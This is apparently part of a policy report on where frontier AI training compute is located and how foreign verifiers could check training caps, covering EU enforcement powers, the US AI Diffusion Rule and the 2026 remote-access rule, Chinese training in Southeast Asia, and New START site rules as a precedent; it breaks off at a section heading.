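Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. These powers give it leverage over developers that want European customers, much as the threat of delisting gives the United States leverage over Chinese companies that want to stay on its exchanges. They don't cover military models or models that a developer never puts on the EU market.

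The AI Office can check Alder's figures against one another. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at the efficiency assumed earlier, and would use roughly 110 gigawatt-hours at New Carlisle's ratio of power to computing. If Alder reported twice that much energy, the AI Office would have a reason to ask questions. But Alder supplies every figure and could make false ones agree. The operator in B does not have to show the EU its own logs unless it falls under EU law for some other reason.

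Stronger powers in Brussels wouldn't fully solve this, because an EU inspector would still need B's consent to enter a data centre there. A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* describes the draft amendments to the act as they stood when Parliament and the Council began negotiations. Both drafts would let the Commission define the AI Office's enforcement powers in more detail, including fines, but the negotiators disagreed over the conditions for inspections.

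If Alder trained in the EU, inspectors could seek entry under European law, and a court could enforce it. A duty to train there would therefore give the EU a chance to check the records against the machines, which the AI Act can't provide. State C, the outside verifier, would gain no such right, and the AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information only with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it.

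## United States rules on where American AI compute may sit

Unlike Europe, the United States hosts most of the world's AI compute, so its officials could reach nearly every important training site without crossing a border, but it has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department published a retention rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It limited how much computing power American companies could place abroad and where they could train their most advanced models. The department decided in May 2025 not to enforce the rule and removed most of it in November 2026.

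No company ever had to comply with the rule, so nobody can measure its effects. But its text is unusually detailed about what a government might demand in return for allowing frontier chip exports.

### Three tiers of countries

The department's export agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), controls advanced AI chips even when a foreign factory makes them, because almost all of them depend on American software or equipment. The rule required a licence to send such chips anywhere in the world, then waived or eased the requirement for favoured buyers. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) describes three tiers:

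- Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies: the United Kingdom, Norway and ten EU members (Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Sweden, Denmark and Finland), along with Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Companies with headquarters there could buy chips almost freely.
- Tier 2 was most of the world, including Israel, Singapore and several members of NATO and the EU. What these countries had in common, in Washington's view, was that they had not yet adopted American-style controls on AI chips.
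- Tier 3 was China, Russia and about twenty other countries under American arms embargoes, which remained almost completely cut off.

Headquarters counted as well as location. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Japan did not belong to tier 1.

The White House summary released with the rule lists the limits on how many advanced chips tier 2 buyers could get. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence. Beyond that, a country could receive the equivalent of 50,000 chips, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with Washington on export controls and security. A tier 2 company that met strict security standards could buy up to 320,000 over two years. According to Gibson Dunn, BIS set the limits for such companies about a year, or one generation, behind the cluster size it thought frontier training would need.

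### The shares for a company with a million chips

Companies from tier 1 could apply for "universal validated end user" status, which let them build data centres in tier 2 without a licence for each shipment. Their chips did not count against the host country's limit, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. In return, the companies had to keep set shares of their computing power in particular places. Gibson Dunn found "no precedent" for this in American export rules.

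AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, reproduces the text. For an American company that owned a million H100s, the shares work out as follows:

| Location | Share of the company's AI computing power | Number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 50% | At least 500,000 |
| United States and the 18 allies together | At least 75% | At least 750,000 |
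| All tier 2 countries together | At most 25% | At most 250,000 |
| Any single tier 2 country | At most 7% | At most 70,000 |

The company would have needed sites in at least four tier 2 countries to use its full allowance of 250,000 chips. A trusted company from an allied country also had to respect the tier 2 limits, but the 50% requirement applied only to American companies, so a French company could have kept all its chips in France.

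The shares were measured in computing power, so the split by number of chips could be quite different. Suppose 400,000 of the company's million chips are a newer type, each equal to 2.5 H100s. The company then has 1.6 million H100-equivalents and could meet the 50% requirement with 320,000 of the newer chips, which would let it keep more than two-thirds of its chips abroad. The shares also covered only chips that the company or its corporate group owned. A developer that rented all its chips had no share to keep at home, though the cloud company that owned them might have.

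The White House presented the 7% limit as a way of expanding American business abroad while "keeping frontier training at home". The limit alone could not have kept training at home, because at the efficiency assumed earlier, 70,000 H100s perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about six weeks and could repeat the Grok 4 run in nearly seven months. The rule therefore also banned trusted companies from training a controlled model outside tier 1, "in whole or in part", without permission from BIS, and from renting out chips for that purpose to a customer from outside tier 1 without such permission. The words "in part" would have covered a run spread over several sites.

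The ban allowed training in any tier 1 country, so an American company could have trained all its models in Norway as long as it kept half its computing power in the United States.

The rule controlled models that were trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and whose developers had not published the weights. The threshold would have risen as better open models appeared, because the rule exempted any model trained with less compute than would be needed to match the best open one. Trusted companies could also fine-tune a controlled model in tier 2 with up to 25% of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with as much compute as Grok 4, that limit is 1.25×10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than the threshold for a controlled model, so a developer could have moved a substantial part of its work abroad.

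### What Washington would have seen

Trusted status came with reporting duties that would have given BIS a good view of American companies' sites abroad. A company had to give BIS 180 days' notice, with the physical address, before sending chips to a data centre in a new location, and 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. Twice a year it had to account for its chips facility by facility, including any it had lost, damaged or resold. It had to keep its records for five years and let BIS review them on site. If it failed to cooperate, BIS could withdraw its status.

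The accounts also covered data centres in the United States, which the rule lists as a tier 1 country, so an export rule would have given the federal government a regular count of the largest companies' domestic chips. The count of installed chips leaves out tier 2, probably through a drafting mistake, but a separate requirement to report the inventory of chips received under the programme would have covered those sites.

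Companies also had to protect the sites against theft. Each data centre needed patrolling guards or intrusion sensors with a 15-minute response, and its server areas could not have windows. The weights of controlled models had to stay on devices that no other organisation used. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the company had to restrict it to a narrow, reviewed interface. An accredited outside assessor had to certify the security of the chips and data every year. Companies also needed procedures to prevent the seizure of their chips, although a company can do little to stop a host government's police from taking them.

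From these requirements, BIS would have learned much more about the chips than about what they were used for. The twice-yearly reports did not have to list training runs or their size in FLOP. Companies had to keep logs of how customers and staff used their systems. An investigator could probably have asked for these logs, but would first have needed a reason to look. Companies from tier 2 had to give BIS lists of their customers, while trusted companies did not. BIS officials would also have needed the host state's consent to act on its territory, whatever the company had promised.

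Other governments would have gained almost no information about where data centres were. BIS kept a public list of approved companies and sites, but a trusted company could choose to list its corporate address instead of the data centre's. State C, the verifier in the earlier example, might have had to rely on satellite images or the US government to learn where Alder trained.

The rules on staff would have been a more serious obstacle if C were China. Companies had to deny unescorted access to the data centre to anyone who had worked for the Chinese government, which would include a Chinese treaty inspector. The wording left room for escorted visits. But Chinese monitoring equipment left on site would have been hard to reconcile with the other security rules, which were meant to remove Chinese chips and network equipment from the company's supply chain. An agreement with China would therefore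 have needed an exemption from the American retention rule before inspectors could do their job.

### A rule that ended with a press release

Allies objected to their ranking. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in tier 1, and the European Commission protested on the day the rule came out. A German company could easily have sent chips to France but would have needed an American licence or special status to send large numbers to Poland, although all three countries are in the EU's single market.

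Chip designers and cloud companies lobbied against the rule for months and warned that delays would drive customers to Chinese suppliers, according to TechRound's *US Scraps Biden Rule That Limited AI Chip Exports*. These companies had sales to lose, and China's chips were weaker, but a country that could buy only 50,000 American chips would still have had a reason to try Chinese ones.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes BIS calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". BIS also complained that the rule had given dozens of countries "second-tier status", according to the risk-intelligence company Kharon.

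The repeal took another eighteen months. *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) reported that BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, the agency then planned to finish by the end of the fiscal year in September, but it missed that date. In the meantime, the original rule remained in the federal code. GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the decision not to enforce the original rule was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

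A foreign government might have relied on the rule as evidence that American frontier training would stay in 19 known countries. It would have lost that assurance through a press release, without a vote in Congress or notice under a treaty. A state can change its own retention rule at any time, and a verifier can't object.

BIS formally removed most of the 2025 rule on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) explains that BIS dropped the export category for model weights but kept its claim to control advanced chips worldwide. The ban on training abroad depended on the model-weight category. Chip licences are now the main federal tool for influencing where American companies build.

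BIS (2026) presented the new measure mainly as a way to stop people from using remote access to get around existing limits, but it also restricts where chips can go. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, where BIS fears that buyers may divert them. Deliveries to qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports them. A qualifying American cloud company can therefore build in Malaysia without the licence that its Malaysian competitor needs. BIS may well find American companies easier to supervise, but the exemption also gives them a commercial advantage over competitors, however well those competitors guard their chips.

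### Campuses in the Gulf

The same week that BIS abandoned the rule, President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which had both been in tier 2. The largest project is a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. At New Carlisle's ratio of power to computing, it would hold about 3.2 million H100-equivalents. Under the 7% limit, American companies would have needed about 45 million H100-equivalents in total, or about 65 sites like New Carlisle, before they could fill the campus.

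Washington now sets conditions for each project instead of general shares. The Emirati company G42 is building the Abu Dhabi campus, and the Commerce Department said that American companies would operate data centres there. In November 2025 the department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. Chip exports to both countries still need licences, so the department can change its conditions with each new order.

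As the home state, the United States can demand records from an American operator, and it can use an export licence to require reports on chips and customers. This arrangement is more opaque to a foreign verifier than the Diffusion Rule it replaced, because the rule was public and American export licences are normally confidential. A third country therefore can't easily tell what G42 has promised or whether it has kept the promise.

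The danger of placing data centres in the Middle East became obvious on 1 March 2026, when Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities there in response to the American military operation Epic Fury. The attacks damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and the fire suppression systems caused water damage. Iran's state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had attacked the site in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations. These details come from Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026).

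Such attacks could hinder verification in several ways. Inspectors would have to leave during a war, and the operator might lose logs stored only at the site. Host governments would also become warier of publishing the location and capacity of data centres. Brookings lists ways to protect data centres, including reinforced buildings, air defences and underground construction. An underground data centre would be safer from drones but much harder to study by satellite, although its power supply and cooling would still be difficult to hide.

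### The same powers, seen from two sides

Brookings identifies three further risks to the United States when its companies build frontier data centres abroad. Spies and insiders may steal model weights or sabotage equipment. The host government may have legal powers to make a company disclose data or change how it operates, and even close allies don't always share American interests. Finally, once a large part of American AI depends on sites abroad, a host state could use them as leverage in a dispute, since moving them would be slow and expensive. Brookings compares this with the world's dependence on chip factories in Taiwan, though it doubts that data centres will become as concentrated.

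These are good reasons for a retention rule, and the Biden administration gave much the same ones for the Diffusion Rule. The case is strongest for training and storing the weights, where a developer could lose its most valuable model in one theft or seizure. It is weaker for running finished models, which often benefits from being close to users.

For state C, however, the host's legal powers are useful. If B can compel Alder to disclose its logs, B can agree to pass them to C. If B has leverage over Alder's home state, C may be able to persuade B to use it. How much C loses from a retention rule therefore depends on the host. The Emirates want American chips and would probably not admit Chinese inspectors against Washington's wishes, so a Chinese verifier would lose little if a campus there moved to Texas. C would lose more if the campus left a host that had less to lose by defying Washington.

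Brookings is asking which kinds of work can go to which countries and on what conditions, and plans to publish its answers over nine months. It does not conclude that frontier compute should always stay in the United States. The project is funded by Google.org, the charitable arm of Google, which builds data centres in many countries. Brookings says the views are solely those of its authors.

Domestic politics may also push compute abroad. Connecting a large site to the American grid can take years, some counties have stopped approving data centres, and several states are considering moratoriums. The Gulf states offer cheap energy, quick permits and investment from their sovereign wealth funds. A new retention rule would have to keep compute in the United States despite those advantages, and American voters' opposition to data centres near them would make that harder.

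### Whether hosting has produced oversight

The United States has about 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022, so it is the best available test of whether having compute leads a government to supervise it. So far, the US government has mostly not done so.

In 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, along with the results of their safety tests. Owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at full speed, had to report each cluster's location and computing power. These reports would have been a useful start for a verifier, but President Trump ended the requirements when he revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

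The main federal arrangement is now the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety. Its commitments are voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they cover internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the Accord is "morally binding" and leaves room for later federal legislation.

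Independent audits are the most promising of the commitments that Free Press Journal lists. But American inspectors gained access to Chinese audit papers only when backed by a statute and the threat of delisting. A company that hires an auditor voluntarily can replace one that asks too many questions, unless the contract or a regulator prevents it.

Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out much of the compute that developers use, are also missing from the Accord's list of signatories. Anthropic has signed, but Amazon runs the New Carlisle site that Anthropic uses and keeps its own logs there. An inspector would compare those logs with Anthropic's, so an audit confined to the signatories could miss the best independent check on their figures.

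California and New York have gone further than the federal government. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. These developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, has similar aims and requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours.

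Both laws apply to the developer, wherever its chips are. A company that moved its training from Texas to Abu Dhabi would still have to report to California, but a cloud company that only hosted the run would not. Neither law gives the state a routine right to enter a data centre and count the chips. The two giant sites described earlier are in Indiana and Tennessee, so California and New York regulate them, if at all, through companies with offices or customers in California or New York.

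As in Russia, having compute sites within the country has not been enough to give the US government their records. The federal government depends largely on what companies volunteer, while California obtains some information without hosting the sites.

If the United States and China agreed to cap training runs, China would ask for logs, chip counts and site visits, and American officials would first need legal authority to demand these from private companies. Congress would also have to decide whether foreign inspectors could enter a data centre over its owner's objection. If frontier training stayed in the United States, negotiators would not need a third government's consent, but they would still have to build nearly all of the inspection system from scratch.

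## Chinese training abroad and the 2026 rules that restrict it

Some of China's leading AI developers have trained models on American chips abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia, because American export controls keep the best chips out of China. Each such run involves China as the developer's home state, the country that hosts the data centre, and the United States, which controls the supply of chips. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts these arrangements, and export controls that China proposed a month earlier could restrict them further. If both work, most Chinese frontier training will take place in China.

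### Renting chips that China could not buy

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but those controls did not cover renting time on the chips. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to January 2009, when BIS concluded that selling computing power through a cloud service was not subject to export rules. BIS confirmed this view in 2014. A Chinese company that couldn't legally buy a leading Nvidia processor could therefore rent one abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains.

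One such arrangement was in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The company Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips there for the Chinese technology group Alibaba, in a data centre owned by the Malaysian company YTL. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributes this to a New York Times report. Alibaba could have used the chips to train new models or run finished ones.

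With a separate landlord, operator and customer, the records of a single run end up in several places:

| Party | What it can normally see | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the building | Power use, deliveries, visitors | What the chips are doing |
| Operator of the chips | Which customer used which chips, and when | The customer's runs at other sites |
| Host state | Whatever it demands from the owner and the operator | Records that the developer keeps in China |
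| Washington | Sales records of American chip companies | Customers of a foreign operator |
| Beijing | The developer's own training records | The operator's logs |

Before November, the US government had little information about who was using AI chips abroad. Exporters didn't need a licence to send chips to Malaysia or Singapore because of the destination alone, so BIS had no licence application to review, and foreign operators had no general duty to tell it who rented the chips. Sales records may reveal little about where chips end up. According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that US officials are investigating, reportedly made deals worth $12 billion with Nvidia for AI chips, some of which may have gone on to China.

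The host state had the strongest powers of the three governments because it could send officials into the data centre. There is little public evidence that Malaysia used those powers to find out what Chinese customers were training. The Business Times did not report a plan to warn data centres there about companies on American blacklists until November 2026.

### What the November rule requires

BIS issued the remote access rule as an interim final rule, which took effect before the public could comment. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, so the details may still change. The rule has two main parts.

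The first applies to data centres anywhere in the world. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced AI chips if they know that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. A subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent company is in China. The same rule covers companies from Macau and the other countries under American arms embargoes, more than twenty in all. In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter can't protect itself by not asking who the customers are.

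Morrison Foerster explain that the licence requirement stays with the chips after the first sale. An operator that moves chips from a Japanese customer to a Chinese one may need a licence for the change, even if it had no part in the original export. Building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't remove the requirement.

Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Like India's bans on new cards, this threat works best on a company that wants to grow, because an operator that needs no more American chips has less to lose.

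The second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Deliveries to companies with American headquarters are exempt but require monthly reports (Stan, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026). BIS did not publish its evidence of diversion for each country (Bureaucracy Times, *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain*, 2026). The Commerce Department also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and further licence requirements.

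The rules exempt recommendation systems, the software that picks what users see in online shops and on social media. A Chinese company can therefore keep a large cluster abroad for recommendations. To check that the company isn't also training a frontier model there, BIS would need the kind of usage logs that a treaty verifier would ask for, because counting the chips doesn't show how they are used.

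### How far below the frontier the threshold lies

Computing power counts as significant above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. American export controls use this unit to compare chips that work with numbers of different lengths. A chip's TPP is

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number,

using its peak speed and whichever length gives the highest result. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it is twice as fast, but each number is half as long, so the product is the same.

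Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,800 gives about 760 H100s. At 40% of their peak speed, these chips would need about a year to reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly ten years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and more than fifty for one of Grok 4's size. New Carlisle has over 900 times as much computing power as 760 H100s.

The American threshold of 760 H100s is also much lower than a verifier would need. For a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, the inspection threshold suggested in the draft clause based on the USMCA was about 3,200 H100-equivalents, roughly four times as high. At New Carlisle's ratio of power to computing, 760 H100s draw about 1.2 megawatts. They would fit in one hall of an ordinary data centre and wouldn't stand out on a satellite image, so BIS will have to learn about such customers from the operators, chip sellers or informants.

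A developer might try to stay under the threshold by renting 700 chips in each of many data centres, but the rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centres". According to Morrison Foerster, these are separate sites that pool their machines over a network, divide up the work and copy data between them, so that they operate as one. A developer would need about 46 batches of 700 chips to complete 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, and using them all for one run would probably make the data centres linked.

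An AI treaty could borrow this idea. Unlike Epoch AI's definition of a site, the American one depends on the network connection, so it would count both halves of a run together even if they were in different cities. The practical drawback is that an inspector can measure the distance between two buildings on a map, but needs network records to establish whether they were used for the same run. Operators can also change the connections within hours.

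The rule also affects records of past projects. Morrison Foerster note that BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centre projects that served Chinese companies remotely. An operator that fears punishment for a past contract has a reason to withhold its logs from foreign governments, including a verifier who only wants to know how large a training run was.

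### Delays at Moonshot and Z.AI

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, usually leaves about six months between major releases. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times in November 2026 that the company expects this interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. If the interval depended only on computing power, a doubling would mean that about half of Moonshot's computing power was abroad. This estimate is crude because research and data also take time, but it suggests that overseas chips provided a substantial share of the company's computing power.

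Its rival Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month. The model has roughly 3 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. One of the sources attributed the delay partly to better American safeguards against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Z.AI had still hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the new restrictions could delay the release until 2027.

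Both accounts come from anonymous sources and describe what companies expected a week after the rule took effect. Existing customers still had most of their 90 days left, so Z.AI's delay up to that point is weak evidence of the rule's effect. The rental market shows early signs of change. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand, and that the price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip had fallen by 7% since the end of October, to $7.19 an hour. The fall could have other causes. If Chinese customers leave, American developers may be able to rent the same chips more cheaply.

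Developers may also need less computing power. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says it performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion. If the company is right, a cap on FLOP would need regular revision wherever the training took place, because a run of a given size would produce a better model each year.

### China's own controls

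Talks in China on limiting exports of model weights and training data had been under way since mid-2026. On 16 October the commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne (October 2026) reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, so a foreign customer could still use a Chinese model that runs in China. Technology developers have already made public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

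The final list isn't in force yet, but exporters already have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026). In early December the two countries' measures stood as follows:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| US licence for chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies | In force since 19 November 2026, open to comment |
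| US deadline for data centres that already do so | 17 February 2027 |
| US licence for advanced chips to the five countries | In force since 19 November 2026, open to comment |
| Chinese controls on 23 AI technologies | Draft of 16 October 2026 |
| Chinese advance registration for those technologies | In force until the final list replaces it |
| Chinese limits on exports of weights and training data in general | Under discussion since mid-2026 |

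A developer that trains in Malaysia has to send its code and data there, and perhaps a partly trained model. If Beijing treated these transfers as exports of a listed technology, the developer would need permission before it could begin. The proposal doesn't order anyone to train in China, so it isn't a localization rule, but strict licensing could have the same effect as a retention rule. It is unclear whether a partly trained model would count as a model "deployed" overseas.

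Beijing could also learn more about training abroad through China's controls. A developer that registers an export has to describe it to the ministry, so the ministry would have a record before the run began. Foreign governments would see that record only if Beijing shared it.

### Chinese chips and the loss of supply records

Chinese developers that bring their training home need chips there, and the United States has reopened one legal source. A January rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) allowed case-by-case licences for sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200. BIS had previously refused such licences by default. The US government would have good records of any chips sold this way, at least up to delivery.

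The alternative is a Chinese chip such as Huawei's Ascend, but American policy makes these chips hard to use outside China. In May 2025 BIS warned that using certain Ascend chips risked breaking American export controls and could lead to fines or prison (*BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*). A Malaysian data centre that depends on American suppliers would be unwise to install them in large numbers. A Chinese developer that can't rent Nvidia chips abroad therefore can't easily rent Chinese ones there either, which gives it another reason to train in China.

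Supply records let a verifier look for chips that nobody has declared. The verifier starts with the number of chips that left the factory, subtracts those at known sites and asks where the rest are. Nvidia and TSMC keep the records for most American-designed chips, and both companies are outside China. If a Chinese company designs a chip and a Chinese factory makes it, the records are in China, and Beijing can decide who reads them.

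The American records already have large gaps. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. Domestic chips would widen these gaps and make it harder to estimate computing power from electricity use. At New Carlisle's ratio, a 100-megawatt site holds about 64,000 H100-equivalents. If a Chinese chip needed twice as much power for the same work, the site would hold only about 32,000. A verifier who didn't know which chips were inside couldn't tell from the site's power supply which figure was right.

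### One government to ask

When Chinese developers train in Southeast Asia, a foreign verifier has more sources of evidence. It can check the developer's logs against the operator's, much as with the cloud company's logs in the Alder example. The host state can admit inspectors without Beijing's consent, though it may want something from the verifier in return. If the run moves to China, the operator will probably be Chinese, and its stored data will come under Article 36 of the Data Security Law, which bars giving data to foreign authorities without approval.

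This loss is easy to exaggerate, because outsiders mainly lose the chance to negotiate access later. No agreement gave foreign inspectors a right to the logs in Johor, and the operator's customers had good reason to want them kept secret. The host states might also have refused access. Malaysia trades heavily with both the United States and China, and admitting American inspectors to a Chinese company's run could have cost it Chinese business. The overseas sites were also never likely to give a full picture of Chinese AI, since China's military could hardly have trusted its most sensitive runs to a foreign data center operator.

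A cap on training would also be harder to enforce if the runs were spread over several countries. Suppose China and the United States agreed on a cap, and a Chinese developer broke it on rented chips in Malaysia. China could say it didn't know because it had no inspectors at the site, and Malaysia could say it had never signed the agreement. The agreement would have to make each party responsible for its companies' runs abroad, and it would still need the cooperation of every country with enough chips to host such a run.

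If Chinese developers could train frontier models only in China, the Chinese government would control the company, the site and the power supply. It could promise that no run would exceed the cap, and it would have few excuses if one did. The United States is in a similar position as long as its developers train at home. The two governments could then trade access to their data centres without asking a third country to take part.

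That argument assumes an agreement with inspections, and the audit dispute is a reason not to assume one. China had full authority over its accounting firms during the years it kept American inspectors out. Because one government was responsible, it was clear who was refusing, but inspectors got access only after Congress threatened to delist Chinese companies. Until there is an AI agreement, moving training runs to China probably leaves outsiders slightly worse off. If an agreement let inspectors into Chinese data centres and chip factories, the move could leave outsiders better off, because they would have fewer countries to search.

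Neither government designed its measures with this in mind. BIS wanted to close a gap in its export limits, and in the rule's text, which Johnson quotes, it stated the aim of hindering companies from "countries of concern" that want to train advanced models. China's ministry named preventing misuse as one purpose of its draft.

The American rule could still support verification, because it requires a licence, to which BIS can attach conditions. BIS could license a Chinese developer to train in Malaysia on condition that the operator sent daily logs to a verifier and let inspectors count the chips. The developer would get computing power it can't get at home, and outsiders could monitor a Chinese frontier run directly. Washington has shown little interest in such a deal. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule in the committee's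 *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said that the best American chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

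## Nuclear arms control: treaties that fix where weapons may be

Unlike the US and Chinese controls on AI training, the nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia included location rules written to help foreign inspectors. The rules limited where each side could keep its missiles, and gave the other side a list of the sites and a right to visit them. Woolf (2010), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, calls such rules "collateral constraints". They make it easier to tell whether a country is keeping to the treaty limits, but they don't reduce the number of weapons.

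### What New START required

New START, which the two countries signed in 2010, allowed each 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, carrying up to 1,550 warheads. A missile is deployed when it is in its launcher.

Article IV of the *New START Treaty* required each side to base its deployed land-based launchers at missile bases and its deployed bombers at air bases. Each side could locate spare missiles only at certain kinds of facility, such as storage depots, repair plants and test ranges, but could take up to 30 days to move them between two such facilities. It could not base any of these weapons outside its national territory. A mobile launcher only had to be "based" at a site, so it could leave on patrol, while a spare missile had to be "located" at a permitted facility unless it was in transit to another.

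The two sides exchanged a database of the numbers, types and locations of their weapons, and notified each other of changes. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier. According to Gottemoeller's *New START*, an article by the chief American negotiator, Russia supplied diagrams of 35 sites open to inspection. The Soviet Union had declared 70 under the 1991 START treaty.

Each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten at operating bases and eight at places such as depots and test ranges, as the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) explains. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one deployed missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them. If the hosts said an object on the missile was not a warhead, the inspectors could check it with a radiation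 detector.

The inspectors named the base within four hours of arriving in the country, and the hosts then had an hour before they had to stop moving weapons out of it. *Exploring Options for Missile Verification* (2023), a study from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, cites Gottemoeller's complaint that Russia could use that hour to drive mobile missiles out of the inspectors' reach. This was legal but made the visits less useful.

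The benefit of New START's location rules went to the foreign verifier, which isn't true of any localization rule discussed so far. The treaty gave neither government much new control over its own forces, since both already knew where their missiles were, and it created no protected market for domestic companies.

### How one missile can prove a breach

Suppose that a treaty did nothing except cap deployed missiles at 700, and a satellite photographed a missile outside a remote warehouse. The picture would prove very little, because the missile could be one of the permitted 700 or a spare. The other side would have to count 701 deployed missiles to show a breach. A site list makes the photograph much more useful:

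1. Each side lists every site where it keeps missiles, with the serial numbers of the missiles at each.
2. The treaty forbids it to keep spare missiles anywhere else, except during a short move between sites.
3. Each side reports its moves, so the other knows which missiles should be on the road.
4. A satellite photographs a spare missile at a warehouse that isn't on the list.
5. The other side checks the reports. If no move explains the missile, its owner has broken the treaty, however many missiles it has in total.

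The verifier can now detect a breach by finding one missile in the wrong place instead of counting all of them. Serial numbers allow a similar check at the listed sites. An inspector who reads a serial number that isn't in the database has found a breach, even if the base holds the correct number of missiles.

Rules on where missiles may be make it risky to bring a hidden missile into a base, where the crews and repair shops are. In a chapter of the UNIDIR study, Woolf argues that such rules raise the cost of a secret force and reduce its military value. The rules don't reveal where a hidden missile is stored. Finding it still takes satellites, spies or defectors, and the list of declared sites helps by showing which sites can be ignored.

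Another advantage of the rule against foreign bases is that each side had only one government to deal with under New START. By contrast, after the Soviet Union collapsed, six successor states had facilities covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, according to Brookings' *The INF Treaty, Russian Compliance and the U.S. Policy Response*. All six had to take on the Soviet obligations, and four of them had to agree how to share the inspections of American sites.

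### Inspectors at the factory gate

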